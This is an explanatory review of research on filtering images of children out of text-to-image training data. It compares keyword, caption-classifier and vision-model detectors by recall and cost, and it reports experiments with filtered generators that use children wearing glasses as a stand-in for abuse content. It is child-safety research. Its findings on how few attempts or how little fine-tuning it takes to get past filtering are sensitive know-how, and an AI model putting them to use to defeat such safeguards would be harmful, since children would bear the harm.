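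Few papers measure these gaps. *VoCap* (2025) checked captions for 50 objects in 50 videos and counted both mistakes and omissions. The captions misidentified the kind of object in 12% of cases, sometimes describing a person when the object was a piece of that person's clothing. They listed 105 properties and left out 7 obvious ones, and they described 62 movements or actions and left out 5. With only 50 objects in the sample, the true rate of misidentified objects could be from about 5% to 24%. Each caption was about one object chosen in advance, so the check could not find objects that a captioner would have ignored.

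No one appears to have published an audit of caption rewriting as a concept filter from start to finish. The Blank Canvas audit comes closest, but it measured the keyword search and the CLIP filter together, so the recall of the captions alone is unknown. There also seem to be no reliable figures for how often current captioners leave out people, misjudge their ages or refuse to describe sensitive images.

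The computing time needed to write captions also makes them hard to use as a filter. Rewriting took about 79% of the 175,000 GPU-hours used to build MONET, or nearly five seconds per image. Aubin and colleagues captioned only the images that had passed every other filter, so the captions came too late to help with safety filtering. At the same rate, captioning the 2.9 billion pairs they started with would have taken about 3.9 million GPU-hours.

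### Words that match when the object is absent

Long captions contain more words that can trigger a filter by mistake. Peng and colleagues found that their captioner often stated what was absent from the image, as in "There are no visible human activities". A keyword list that includes "human" matches this sentence even though the image shows no people. Captioners also copy text from signs. The team's example is the word "RUBBISH", which could make an object detector search for rubbish. Similarly, a filter for children might remove a photograph of an empty road because the caption quotes a sign that reads "CHILDREN CROSSING".

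The team removed negative statements after the captioner had finished, but tried to prevent it from copying signs in advance. They used about half of its instructions to forbid transcribing text or speculating. Both steps need some care in a concept filter. For example, if a caption reads "No adults are visible, only two children", deleting the whole sentence also removes the mention of the children.

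Chen and colleagues want their generator to draw readable text, so they ask the captioner to copy every sign exactly. The captioner puts the words in quotation marks and lists them again in a separate field. A developer could use this format to ignore quoted words in a keyword search but keep them for training.

Negations and signs are two examples of a wider problem. Hsu, Kirtane and Huang (2026), in *Not Every Mention Is a Claim*, examined captions from five models for words that name an object without claiming that it is there. They distinguish four cases:

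- negation, as in "no cars are visible";
- purpose, as in "a bench for people to sit on";
- depiction, as in "a painting of a ship";
- hedging, as in "possibly a remote control".

In captions of 2,000 random photographs per model, such mentions made up 1.3% of all object mentions by LLaVA-1.5, an older captioner, and 4.2% to 5.0% of those by four newer ones. In the larger collection that the team built for testing, negation accounted for only 5% to 19% of such mentions by the newer captioners, so removing negative statements would leave most of the problem.

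An error rate of a few per cent can still mean many mistakes when the concept is rare. In the invented dataset described at the start, 950,000 of the million images do not show the concept. Suppose the concept is children, and 1% of those 950,000 images have a caption such as "a playground for children". A keyword filter would wrongly remove these 9,500 images.

Whether some of these matches are mistakes depends on the developer's definition and priorities. Creţu and colleagues count a painting of a child as an image of a child, so a filter that uses their definition should remove an image captioned "a painting of a girl". A developer who puts recall first may also want to remove, or at least check, an image captioned "possibly a child".

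A language model that reads the whole caption handles negation much better than a word search. Hsu and colleagues tested two existing methods of counting invented objects. The first matches words, and it wrongly counted 30% to 68% of negated mentions as inventions, depending on the captioner. The second uses a language model to judge whether the caption implies that the object is present, and it wrongly counted 0% to 14% of them. The second method still treated more than half of the hedged and depicted objects as claimed to be present. A caption classifier for a concept filter would probably have similar strengths, but its instructions would have to specify whether paintings and guesses count.

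### Invented content

Captioners also describe things that are not there. OpenAI's short caption for one photograph describes the contents of a jar as "rhubarb liqueur", while the long caption describes them as pieces of rhubarb "waiting to be pickled". A filter for alcohol would remove the image only if it were paired with the short caption.

Hsu and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5 invented 28.2% of the objects it claimed were present, while the newer captioners invented 5.7% to 8.9%. They checked these claims against existing labels for 80 kinds of object, so the figures may include some real objects that the labels missed. If we add mentions that don't claim an object is present, about 10% to 13% of the newer captioners' object mentions could mislead a keyword search.

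*HalDec-Bench* (Saito, Shinoda and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter standard. People checked about 104,000 sentences from captions and counted a sentence as incorrect if any detail was wrong. GPT-5 made an error in 6.5% of its sentences and ShareGPT4V in 26.6%. For many captioners, the most common errors were wrong attributes, such as colour or texture. Describing a red coat as brown doesn't affect a filter that removes images of people, but a filter that removes images of children could miss a teenager described as a young woman.

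The team then tested whether other models could find the errors. Each one gave every sentence a score for how well it matched the image. The table shows how often a model scored a correct sentence above an incorrect one, in per cent, so guessing would give 50:

| Model checking the captions | ShareGPT4V's captions | GPT-4o's captions | Gemini 3 Pro's captions | GPT-5's captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
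| Gemini 3 Pro | 85.2 | 80.7 | 54.2 | 75.8 |
| GPT-5 | 85.4 | 72.3 | 60.4 | 69.8 |
| Llama 4 (400B) | 81.1 | 71.9 | 53.0 | 65.1 |
| GPT-4o | 75.8 | 58.2 | 58.9 | 55.9 |
| BLIP | 53.5 | 52.5 | 52.0 | 50.1 |

BLIP, an older model that developers have often used to clean training data, was barely better than chance at detecting caption errors. The stronger models found many of ShareGPT4V's errors but fewer of those made by better captioners, which are rarer and subtler. Every model also tended to do worse on errors in the number of objects or the direction they faced.

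Models scored their own captions leniently. Gemini 3 Pro, the best checker overall, scored only 54.2 on its own captions. This is not entirely due to leniency, since the other models also had trouble detecting Gemini's errors. GPT-4o provides clearer evidence of leniency, because it gave higher scores to its own incorrect sentences than to Llama 4's.

An imperfect checker can still clean up a dataset if the developer is willing to discard a lot of text. When Saito and colleagues kept only the 20% of GPT-4o's sentences that a smaller version of Llama 4 had scored highest, 5.0% of those sentences still contained an error. Such a selection could cause a concept filter to miss images. If the checker gives a low score to a correct sentence about a child and the developer deletes it, the filter could lose the only evidence that the image shows a child.

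Chen and colleagues built a check of this kind into the data preparation for LLaDA-Image. The model Qwen3.6 compares each caption with its image and grades it as faithful, slightly wrong or hallucinated. Hallucinated captions, which mention an object, person or text that is clearly not in the image, are discarded. Qwen3.6 was also one of the two models that wrote the captions, so it probably graded some of its own work and may have been too lenient. Chen and colleagues do not report how many captions failed or how often the grades were right.

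The grading instructions cover invented objects, wrong details and badly copied text, but not omitted objects or people. The caption "waves on a sandy beach" would pass as faithful for a photograph of a beach with a child in the distance, and a keyword filter for children would then keep the photograph.

Peng and colleagues used a different model from their captioner to check each label. They showed it the part of the image inside the box and asked whether this matched the label, yes or no. When they later checked 24,000 boxes by hand, they found errors in 3.3%. Asking a vision-language model directly whether a whole image shows the concept also has the advantage that the model must answer, whereas a captioner may not mention the concept.

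## Finding every image of a child: more than 20 detectors compared

Creţu and colleagues compared more than 20 ways of finding children in image-text data, from a two-word keyword list to vision-language models. Their study is the most thorough public evaluation of this kind of filter. Creţu presented the results at a leading security conference in 2026 (Koltermann, 2026, *Dataset Filtering Provides Only Limited Protection Against CSAM Generation in Text-to-Image Models*).

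### The proposal behind the benchmark

Thorn's *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024), written with All Tech Is Human, asks developers of open-source generators to make their "best efforts" to keep images of children out of training data that contains adult sexual content. This should make the model less able to combine the two, even in response to an innocent prompt, and harder to fine-tune to produce abuse images. Developers can remove either the images of children or the sexual content. Creţu and colleagues tested removing the images of children.

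At least ten companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Stability AI, joined the initiative in April 2024 (Polgar (2024), *All Tech Is Human Partners with Thorn and Leading Tech Companies*). Their commitment, as worded in Thorn's *Safety by Design Three Month Progress Report*, is looser than the recommendation because they promise to address the risk of having children alongside adult sexual content in their training data but don't specify how. Thorn wrote in *Safety by Design* (2025), its review of the first year, that more companies needed measures against this risk. Creţu told Koltermann that many companies support the recommendations without disclosing which measures they use or how well these work.

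### Two sets of labelled images

To measure recall, the researchers needed images that people had already checked for children. Largely the same team had built such a set from CC3M, a Google collection of web images with cleaned-up alt text. *A Manually Annotated Image-Caption Dataset for Detecting Children in the Wild* (Kireev, Meier and colleagues, 2025) describes how they built it.

About 2.27 million of CC3M's images were still online. Few of them show children, so labelling a random sample would have taken a lot of work for each child found. The team first ran YOLO-11, an object detector that also recognises statues, cartoons and parts of bodies. It found people in 951,217 images, and the team drew 10,000 of these at random.

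Two researchers labelled every image. They counted as a child anyone who looked more likely than not to be under 18, including children in drawings and sculptures and children whose faces were hidden. They went by appearance alone and did not look up who the person was. They found a child in 1,675 images and none in 8,262, and could not agree on 63.

Kireev and colleagues report a Cohen's kappa of about 0.98, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, and conclude that the task is well defined. But that value corresponds to the 63 disagreements that remained after the two researchers had discussed their differences. Two people working separately would probably agree less often.

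If YOLO-11 overlooked a child, the image could not enter the sample. Other detectors would probably have trouble detecting that child too, so recall on the whole of CC3M may be lower than recall on the sample. The false positive rates apply only to images with people in them.

The second set is the 2,000 LAION-Face images described earlier, 237 of which show a child. Every image in LAION-Face contains a face that software could detect, and the captions are unedited text from the web.

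The table shows the main results, in per cent. The keyword lists match whole words unless the table says otherwise.

| Detector | CC3M recall | CC3M false positive rate | CC3M precision | LAION-Face recall | LAION-Face false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Child" and "children" | 10.6 | 0.3 | 88.1 | 5.5 | 0.5 |
| 211 terms | 39.5 | 3.6 | 69.0 | 28.3 | 2.7 |
| 556 terms | 46.0 | 6.7 | 58.3 | 32.5 | 4.2 |
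| 556 terms, matched inside words too | 57.0 | 24.7 | 31.9 | 37.6 | 14.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 reading the caption | 58.8 | 5.9 | 66.7 | 67.5 | 7.0 |
| Amazon Rekognition (faces) | 64.1 | 5.1 | 71.7 | 86.1 | 7.1 |
| LLaVA looking at the image | 87.9 | 10.9 | 62.0 | 80.2 | 3.0 |
| LLaVA with image and caption | 89.8 | 13.0 | 58.4 | 85.7 | 3.9 |
| The same, or any of 556 terms | 91.5 | 18.5 | 50.0 | 86.1 | 7.8 |
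| The same, or any of 556 terms matched inside words too | 93.9 | 35.0 | 35.2 | 87.3 | 18.1 |

### What longer keyword lists add

The shortest list misses most child images because only about one in nine has "child" or "children" in its caption. To extend it, Creţu and colleagues sorted the synonyms from their dictionaries into those that always mean someone underage, such as "toddler", and those with other meanings, such as "munchkin". The 211-term list contains the unambiguous words, their misspellings and a few ambiguous words that people often use for children, such as "girl", "baby" and "teen". On the CC3M sample, it found about 480 more child images than the shortest list but also wrongly flagged about 270 more images without children.

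The 556-term list adds the remaining ambiguous words, including "cherub", "rascal" and "young woman", and words for relatives, such as "niece" and "grandson". Half of the 345 new terms are ages, from "one month old" to "17-year-old". The new terms matched only about 110 more child images, along with about 260 more false positives. By this stage the list contained most of the words people use for children, and the captions of the child images it still missed often did not mention a child.

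The researchers tried every list with both whole-word matching and substring matching, which finds "brat" in "celebration". Whole-word matching also compares pairs and triples of words with the list, so it can find "babes in arms". With the two-word list, the choice hardly matters because few other words contain "child". With the 556-term list, switching to substring matching raised recall on CC3M from 46.0% to 57.0% and the false positive rate from 6.7% to 24.7%.

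That gain is little more than random deletion would have achieved. Whole-word matching had missed 54% of the child images. Substring matching caught about a fifth of those, but it also flagged about a fifth of the images without children that whole-word matching had kept. On LAION-Face, it caught 8% of the missed child images and flagged 11% of the others, which is no better than random deletion.

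This is probably because some keywords on the list appear inside other words. "Tad" is in "stadium", "lad" is in "ladder", "salad" and "lady", and "son" is in "season" and "person". CC3M's developers had replaced names in the captions with general words, such as "actor" for Harrison Ford. When the replacement was "person", substring matching flagged the image regardless of the person's age.

### A language model reading the caption

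DeepSeek-V3, a large language model, classified captions better than any keyword list. On CC3M, it found slightly more child images than the 556-term list with substring matching and produced less than a quarter as many false positives. It also found more child images than the same list with whole-word matching, and produced fewer false positives.

The wording of the instructions made a large difference to detection. Kireev and colleagues had asked DeepSeek-V3 whether the caption refers to a child, and the model caught only 45.9% of the child images, with a false positive rate of 3.3%. Creţu and colleagues asked whether the image was more likely than not to contain a child, and defined a child as anyone under 18, real or fictional. Recall rose to 58.6% and the false positive rate to 6.2%. The new question lets the model guess from the situation the caption describes, and many captions only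 hint at a child.

Kireev and colleagues read the captions that DeepSeek-V3 had missed with the original question and found some that it should have flagged, such as "group of high school students standing by locker". "Happy family on the beach" was less certain but still suggested a child. Other captions gave no clue, such as one that mentioned only a humpback whale washed up on a beach, although the photograph also showed a child. Better instructions or a better language model can help with captions like the first, but not with those that give no clue.

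Asking DeepSeek-V3 to explain its reasoning before answering made almost no difference on CC3M, but it raised recall on LAION-Face from 57.0% to 67.5%. This is surprising because Kireev and colleagues had expected caption classifiers to do worse on captions messier than CC3M's. Keyword lists did worse on LAION-Face. The higher recall with DeepSeek-V3 may be because LAION-Face captions still contain names, and a language model may associate some of them with child actors or young singers. Creţu and colleagues did not test this explanation.

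### Detectors that look at the image

Most existing software for finding children locates each face in an image, estimates the person's age, and flags the image if the youngest person appears to be under 18. Creţu and colleagues tested six such estimators. Amazon Rekognition, a commercial service, did best on LAION-Face, where every image has a detectable face, with a recall of 86.1%. On CC3M its recall was 64.1%, and the weakest of the six had a recall of 46.3%. The software can't flag a child without finding a face, so it misses children who have turned away from the camera or are only partly in the picture.

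Examining bodies as well as faces did not help much. *Artificial Intelligence as a Tool for Combating Child Labour* (2026), which describes a camera system for spotting child workers, says that the model MiVOLO uses both so that it can still judge age when a face is small, averted or covered. MiVOLO has excellent scores on standard tests of age estimation, but the paper warns that such scores carry over poorly to other data. In Creţu's benchmark, including bodies raised MiVOLO's recall from 46.3% to 46.9% on CC3M and left it at 59.1% on LAION-Face.

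A vision-language model can use the whole scene. The researchers showed each image to a small version of LLaVA and asked, "Does this image contain a child?" It detected 87.9% of the child images in CC3M, nearly 24 percentage points more than Amazon's service, but its false positive rate was twice as high. On LAION-Face, LLaVA detected 80.2% and Amazon's service 86.1%. A developer who tested the detectors on only one of these datasets could easily have chosen the worse detector for the other.

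Adding a definition of "child" to the question lowered LLaVA's recall on CC3M from 87.9% to 84.2%, although the same kind of definition had helped DeepSeek-V3. LLaVA's false positive rate also fell, from 10.9% to 7.7%, so the definition may simply have made it less likely to answer yes. Telling LLaVA that it could use the caption raised both rates.

LLaVA may have had a small advantage on CC3M, because its developers had trained it on 595,000 images from that collection, including 1,983 of the 10,000 test images. When Creţu and colleagues left out those test images, recall changed by no more than two or three points and LLaVA remained the best detector. Some of the differences between the last few rows of the table are no larger than that.

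### The price of the last few per cent

LLaVA with the caption caught about 1,500 of the 1,675 child images in the CC3M sample. To catch some of the other 170, Creţu and colleagues tried adding several second detectors under the union rule:

| Added to LLaVA with the caption | More child images caught | More other images flagged | Other images per extra child image |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 with explanation | 32 | 370 | 12 |
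| 556 terms, whole words | 28 | 450 | 16 |
| 556 terms, matched inside words too | 69 | 1,820 | 26 |

The last combination had the highest recall, 93.9%, so Creţu and colleagues used it to filter CC3M. Nearly two thirds of the images it flagged in the sample did not show a child.

The share of removed images that showed no child was even higher in the full dataset. The filter removed 27.2% of CC3M, or about 617,000 image-text pairs. If its recall was the same as in the sample, about 151,000 of these showed a child, for a precision of 24%. Precision was higher in the sample, at 35.2%, because the sample contained only images with people. At the sample's error rates, the filter removed about 427,000 images in which YOLO-11 had found people and 190,000 in which it had found nobody. Some of the 190,000 were probably pictures of lambs and puppies, which are on the keyword list, or of stadiums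 and salads.

A cascade could have saved most of those 190,000. Kireev and colleagues had already run YOLO-11 on the whole dataset, so they could have run LLaVA on only the 42% of images in which YOLO-11 detected people. However, the filter would then have missed any child that YOLO-11 had overlooked.

The keyword list was an even worse trade-off on LAION-Face. Adding it to LLaVA with the caption raised recall from 85.7% to 87.3%, but also raised the false positive rate from 3.9% to 18.1%. Across the dataset's 34.3 million images, that means removing about 65,000 more images with children and about 4.3 million more without them. A developer who regards every remaining child image as dangerous might accept even that, but using DeepSeek-V3 instead of the keyword list would have raised recall to 90.7% with a false positive rate of only 10.0%. The researchers did not use it because of the time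 and money it would have taken.

### Time and money

A keyword search takes very little computation. At the speed Creţu and colleagues measured, one processor could search two billion captions for all 556 terms in less than five days.

LLaVA takes about 0.17 seconds to examine an image on one graphics processor (GPU). Filtering LAION-Face took nine days on eight A100s, a common type of data-centre GPU. At 0.17 seconds per image, two billion images would take about 100,000 GPU-hours, which is more than ten years on one GPU or four days on 1,000. Creţu and colleagues report that training the first versions of Stable Diffusion took tens of thousands of GPU-hours, so filtering the data this way could take as much GPU time as training the model.

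The best detector on LAION-Face, with a recall of 92.4%, combined Amazon Rekognition with DeepSeek-V3. It took 7.5 seconds per image, almost all of it spent waiting for DeepSeek-V3 to generate its explanation. Each image cost about a tenth of a cent, almost all of which was Amazon's fee. Creţu and colleagues calculate that processing two billion images one after another would take 476 years. They estimate that LAION-Face alone would take 11,920 days and cost $23,400. The number of days seems to be a mistake, since 34.3 million images at 7.5 seconds each would take about 2,980 days.

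These waiting times depend on how many requests the companies accept at once. Creţu and colleagues note that DeepSeek limits them, but Kireev and colleagues could classify 10,000 captions in as little as an hour by sending requests in parallel. A large developer could also download DeepSeek-V3 and run it on its own machines. At the price per image that Creţu and colleagues expected to pay for LAION-Face, processing two billion images would cost about $1.4 million.

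That is a lot for a university but not for a company that trains large image generators. Manual labelling would cost far more. The researcher who sorted LAION images for Mayilvahanan and colleagues did at most 1,000 an hour. Checking each of two billion images once at that speed would cost at least $24 million at $12 an hour, which is what Creţu and colleagues paid people to rate generated images. Manual labelling would also have errors, since some of the disagreements between Kireev's labellers arose because one of them had overlooked a child in the background.

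### How many children remained

To estimate the residue, Creţu and colleagues multiplied the size of each dataset by the share of child images and by the share of those that the filter misses. For CC3M, they also had to allow for the images without people:

2,267,817 × 0.419 × 0.169 × (1 − 0.939) ≈ 9,800

This is a minimum, because it assumes that YOLO-11 never missed a child. For LAION-Face, they used the same filter, which had a recall of only 87.3% there:

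34,325,695 × 0.119 × (1 − 0.873) ≈ 519,000

The filtered version of CC3M contains about 1.65 million images, so children still appear in about 0.6% of them, down from 7%. In LAION-Face the share fell from 11.9% to about 2.1%.

The LAION-Face figure is uncertain because it depends on a sample with only 237 child images. The filter's true recall could plausibly be between about 82% and 91%, which would leave between 370,000 and 720,000 child images in the dataset. The filter's error rates on the sample imply that it should have removed 26.3% of LAION-Face, close to the 26.7% it actually removed, so the sample seems to represent the dataset well in that respect.

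Only the best detector on CC3M found about 94% of child images, although Koltermann reports that figure for the tested methods in general. The same detector's recall was seven points lower on LAION-Face. If 7% of a two-billion-image dataset showed children, a filter with 93.9% recall would miss about 8.5 million child images, and one with 87.3% recall would miss about 18 million.

### Why another team measured 99%

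*Neglected Risks* (Caetano, dos Santos and colleagues, 2025) also used LLaVA to find children in training data, with the aim of protecting their privacy. It reported a recall of 99.0% and a false positive rate of 24.4% on pictures from #PraCegoVer, a collection of Instagram posts with Portuguese captions.

To find test images, the researchers searched the posts' text for words related to nine topics, including children, family, school, beach and work, and sampled 500 posts for each. From these 4,500 posts they picked 701 images of identifiable children and 663 images without children. They also used the text to check their labels, for example to tell a teenager from an adult, but gave LLaVA only the images.

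Choosing images by their captions can still make an image detector look better, because people tend to mention a child who is easy to see. In Kireev's results on CC3M, Amazon's face detector caught 64.1% of the child images and DeepSeek-V3, reading only captions, caught 45.9%. At least one of them caught 75.3%, so both must have caught 64.1 + 45.9 − 75.3 = 34.7%. Amazon's detector therefore caught 34.7/45.9, or 76%, of the child images that DeepSeek-V3 caught, but only 54% of the rest. Its measured recall would have been 76% instead of 64% if it had been tested only on the images DeepSeek-V3 caught.

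Caetano and colleagues also used a narrower definition, which left out drawings and children whose faces were not visible. They reasoned that such images do little harm to anyone's privacy. This is sensible for their purpose, but it removes many of the hardest cases from the test. A developer who wants to stop a generator from learning what a child's body looks like would need to find those images too.

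The change in wording contributed little to the high score. When Caetano and colleagues asked whether there were any children in the picture, without exceptions, the same model still caught 98.3%. A similar version of LLaVA caught 90.0% when Creţu and colleagues asked nearly the same question on CC3M, so most of the gap between the two studies seems to come from the test images. Caetano and colleagues also tried 72 combinations of model, question and answering style on the same images and reported the best, which would have inflated the result a little.

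Adding exceptions to the question can ruin a detector. Another version of LLaVA, which uses the Mistral language model, caught 87.0% of the child images when the question was simple. When the question included an instruction to ignore drawings and hidden faces, its recall fell to 14.7% and its false positive rate rose from 6.2% to 62.1%, so it was more likely to flag an image without a child than an image with one.

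The 24.4% false positive rate is also unrepresentative, but it makes the model look worse than it is. When Caetano and colleagues ran their best model on all 272,245 images in the cleaned collection, it flagged only 15.4% of them, fewer than it would have if it wrongly flagged 24.4% of ordinary images without children. The test images without children were unusually hard because the team had deliberately included some that looked similar to pictures of children.

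The team then tested the same model on 100,000 photographs from Open Images, a Google collection with labels such as "boy" and "woman". Half the photographs had a label for a child. Recall dropped to 71.7%, with a false positive rate of 16.2%. The measured recall is probably too low, because many of the "girls" were adult women, and the model was right not to flag them. The labels also included children with hidden faces, who were excluded in the question given to the model. But some misses were real, and many of these were teenagers who looked like adults. Caetano and colleagues conclude that their method cannot guarantee the removal of every child.

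### What newer models might change

By late 2026, the version of LLaVA that Creţu and colleagues used was several generations old. A newer vision-language model would probably detect more small or half-hidden children and make fewer mistakes with dolls and crowds, both of which caused errors in Caetano's detector. It should also be more accurate when a question contains exceptions.

How much newer models would help with teenagers is less clear. *Artificial Intelligence as a Tool for Combating Child Labour* describes the accuracy of age estimators as collapsing for adolescents, and people also have trouble judging teenagers' ages. Kireev's labellers could not settle 63 images, and most of those disputes were about age. These images have no agreed label to score a detector against, so a developer has to decide whether to remove everyone who might be under 18.

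Vision-language models now lead on age estimation, but Imgrund, Hanfeld and colleagues (2026), in *When a Zero-Shooter Cheats*, found that the models often take a shortcut by identifying the person and inferring their age from memorized information. This fails when a model mistakes an unknown person for a celebrity, so a child filter could miss a 15-year-old misidentified as a famous adult.

*VLAgeBench* (2026) also tests how closely vision-language models estimate a person's age in years. *Out of the box age estimation through facial imagery* (Simiao Ren, 2026) compares these models with specialised age estimators. Such tests use pictures of faces, so they don't measure whether a model would find a child at the edge of a beach photograph or in a cartoon.

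No one appears to have published results for a newer model on either of Creţu's labelled sets. The experiment would be cheap, since the CC3M labels are public and Kireev and colleagues spent only about $12 to test Amazon Rekognition and DeepSeek-V3 on all 10,000 pairs. But the images have been on the web for years, so a newer model may have seen many of them in training.

When Creţu and colleagues replaced LLaVA's language component with the Vicuna model, recall on CC3M rose from 87.9% to 90.0% and the false positive rate fell from 10.9% to 8.0%. Nearly doubling that model's size brought no further gain. With the caption and the 556 terms added, the Vicuna version reached 94.0% recall, almost the same as the original combination.

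Even a newer model with 97% recall would miss about 4.2 million images of children in a dataset of two billion images, if 7% of them showed children. Creţu and colleagues therefore suggest studying which images a generator learns the most from about children. If it learns almost nothing from a tiny figure in the distance, developers could concentrate on detecting the images that matter more.

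## What models trained without child images could still do

The number of children left in a dataset only indirectly indicates what a generator trained on it can draw. Creţu and colleagues tested this directly by training image generators from scratch on CC3M and LAION-Face, using each dataset both in full and without the images their filter had flagged. Both filtered datasets still contained images of children that the filter had missed.

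### Children wearing glasses

Researchers can't test such a filter by trying to generate the images it is supposed to prevent. In the United States, it is illegal to generate sexual images of children on purpose, even to find out whether a model is safe. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that this ban also applies to the hotlines that may lawfully store abuse images.

Creţu and colleagues therefore chose a harmless stand-in, a child wearing glasses, in which the glasses take the place of sexual content. Like nudity, glasses can change how recognisable a person is and how old they look. The team left pictures of glasses in the training data, just as a developer who removes only images of children would leave in pictures of naked adults.

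The generators had the same design as the first versions of Stable Diffusion. The filtered and unfiltered models started from identical weights and used the same training settings, data order and random noise. Given the same prompt and starting noise, a filtered and an unfiltered model often drew people with similar clothes and poses against similar backgrounds, but the person from the filtered model looked older. The differences therefore probably came from the filtering.

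Only the U-Net, the part that creates the image, was new. The text encoder came from CLIP, which had learned words that refer to children from unfiltered data.

The team recruited 1,135 people through Prolific, an online platform for paid studies, to judge the images. Each person saw 12 images from a single experiment, so that they would not compare one model with another. For each image, they rated how confident they were that it showed a child wearing glasses, from −3 (very confident it did not) to 3 (very confident it did), and estimated the age of the youngest person in it. Any rating above zero counted as a success. The 2,400 images received about five ratings each, and raters sometimes disagreed.

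### How many attempts a user needs

If each attempt succeeds with probability r, the chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

Creţu and colleagues report the smallest n for which this chance reaches 95%. A model that succeeds half the time needs five attempts. When r is small, n is about 3/r, by the same arithmetic as the rule of three.

The filtered CC3M model needed 12 attempts and the filtered LAION-Face model needed 9, which correspond to success rates of about 23% and 30%. With more carefully chosen prompts, they needed 9 and 7 attempts. Koltermann reports that filtering added up to about ten attempts, so the unfiltered CC3M model probably needed about two.

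Needing ten more attempts does little to stop an attacker when each takes seconds. Creţu and colleagues suggest that a developer choose a period, such as 20 years, and require that a given attacker be unlikely to succeed in less time. At ten seconds per image, an attacker could make 63 million attempts in 20 years, so the success rate would have to be below about one in 21 million.

A defence is weak if someone can get past it in a few attempts. Needing many attempts would not prove that it is strong, because a determined person could leave a computer running for days, and an untested prompt might work much better.

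The team takes the lower number for LAION-Face as a sign that filtering would do even less for companies that train on billions of images. But a larger share of children also remained in LAION-Face than in CC3M, and LAION-Face consists of pictures with faces, so size may not be the only reason for the lower number.

The experiment also doesn't show how many of the successes depended on children the filter missed, because it did not include a model trained on the same data with no children at all. Such a model might still generate young-looking adults whom raters would take for teenagers, and these would count as successes too.

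### Older children

Filtering raised the children's apparent ages more than the number of attempts would suggest. In the images that counted as successes, the average estimated age rose from 7.6 to 15.0 for CC3M and from 7.4 to 15.4 for LAION-Face. After adjusting for style and image quality, the team found that filtering made the children look about 6 to 8 years older, depending on the dataset and the prompts.

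Images of a 16-year-old and a 5-year-old count equally as successes, so the filter probably made young children much harder to generate than the total of 12 attempts suggests. This may be because the detectors missed teenagers more often than small children, which would have made the children left in the training images older on average. Teenagers also accounted for many of the misses in Caetano's study of child detection.

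The age shift makes the filter more useful than the attempts alone would suggest, but it does not solve the problem, because an image of a 15-year-old is still an image of a child under both the team's definition and the law. Later fine-tuning also largely undid the protection.

### A stricter test of combining two concepts

Glasses are an imperfect stand-in because many children wear them. The filter probably missed some photographs of children with glasses, so a filtered model could have learned the combination from those examples. That would make the stand-in easier to produce than sexual images of children, if the developer has removed those.

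Kale and colleagues ruled this out in a smaller experiment with CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. They tested whether a generator could draw a blond person with glasses when its training data included no such images. The data contained 4,000 images of blond people without glasses, and between 64 and 4,000 images of people with glasses who were not blond.

The model produced the combination about 0.1% of the time with 750 images of glasses and 1.5% of the time with 1,000. By the measure that Creţu and colleagues use, the number of attempts needed would drop from about 3,000 to about 200.

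The team then repeated the test with black hair and a generation method intended to bring out whatever ability the model had. This time, 64 images of glasses were enough for a success rate of 9%, and 250 images for 27%, which correspond to 32 and 10 attempts respectively. The two sets of results aren't strictly comparable because the hair colour also changed, but they suggest that a filter can look far more effective in a weak test than in a strong one.

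Kale and colleagues conclude that partial cleaning "may be effective, though the bar is high". Their models generated only small, closely cropped faces, and they note that the threshold may differ for larger models.

Other evidence suggests that a filter need not be perfect. *How Many Images Does It Take?* (2024) found that generators began to imitate a person's face or an artist's style after training on roughly 200 to 600 images of it. Creţu and colleagues cite this work when they suggest that automated filters might one day remove enough images of children to prevent users from generating them by prompting alone. Their own filter left at least 9,800 in CC3M. But the threshold for one person's face may be a poor guide to the threshold for a concept as broad as children.

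### A cartoon character as a test of perfect filtering

A better detector could reduce the number of missed images, so Creţu and colleagues also asked what would happen if a filter missed nothing. They could not remove every image of a child from a large dataset, so they chose a concept that was certain to be absent. Sprigatito, a cat-like Pokémon character, was released in November 2022, after Stable Diffusion 1.4 had been trained. For this character, the model was equivalent to one trained on perfectly filtered data.

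The team asked the model for Sprigatito by name and with 20 different descriptions, repeating each prompt five times. It never drew the character. They then fine-tuned it on 200 pictures from a Google search and asked for Sprigatito wearing glasses. One of the researchers judged that 87 of 100 images showed this.

The name "gatito" might have helped, because it is Spanish for "small cat" and the model already knew about cats. So the team scrambled the letters into a meaningless word and tried again. The model still learned to draw the character, but it could not reliably add glasses until the team fine-tuned more of the model, after which 85 of 100 images were successful. A meaningful name was therefore not essential, though it may have made the task easier.

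The experiment shows that a model can learn something absent from its original training data and combine it with something it learned earlier. Ren and colleagues had found much the same with painters' styles, each of which their model learned from about 22 paintings. If anyone can download and fine-tune a model, even a perfect filter cannot guarantee that the model won't learn the concept later.

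The experiment's implications for children are less clear. Sprigatito has one fixed design, while children vary in age and appearance, so 200 pictures might teach a model much less about them. But a model trained on pictures of adults has already learned most of what a human body looks like, and may need fewer examples of children than of an unfamiliar character.

The failure of the first prompts may also overstate how well filtering would work for children. Sprigatito has particular markings that an image either shows or lacks, but a picture of a small adult with a round face could pass for a child. The text encoder was also trained before the character existed, whereas a reused encoder has normally learned the concept of a child. A model trained on perfectly filtered photographs might therefore still produce some images that people judge to be of children.

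### What else the filter removed

Photographs of children also show their parents, toys and surroundings. Creţu and colleagues tested whether filtering harmed related concepts by generating 50 images with each model for each of "playground", "mother" and "woman", and asking people to rate them.

The main filter, chosen for its high recall, also removed many images without children, so they trained another pair of models using filters with far fewer false positives and slightly lower recall. The table compares each filtered model with the unfiltered model for the same dataset. A dash means the difference was not statistically significant.

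| | CC3M, main filter | CC3M, fewer false positives | LAION-Face, main filter | LAION-Face, fewer false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the image shows a playground, on the seven-point scale | – | −0.9 | −2.3 | −1.8 |
| Age of the oldest person in "mother" images, in years | +12.5 | +13.6 | +8.8 | – |
| Odds that a "mother" image looks like art or a doll | – | ×3.6 | ×3.7 | ×3.4 |
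| Odds that a "woman" image looks like art or a doll | – | – | ×2.2 | – |

LAION-Face contains only pictures with faces, and the faces in playground pictures mostly belong to children, so the filter probably removed most of the dataset's playground pictures. More than half of CC3M's images show no people, so the CC3M model trained with the main filter would still have had enough pictures of empty playgrounds to learn from.

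On CC3M, the filter with fewer false positives nevertheless led to worse results on playgrounds. It used DeepSeek-V3 to judge from the caption whether the picture was likely to include a child, and a mention of a playground may well have been enough for a positive result. The main filter's keyword list does not include "playground".

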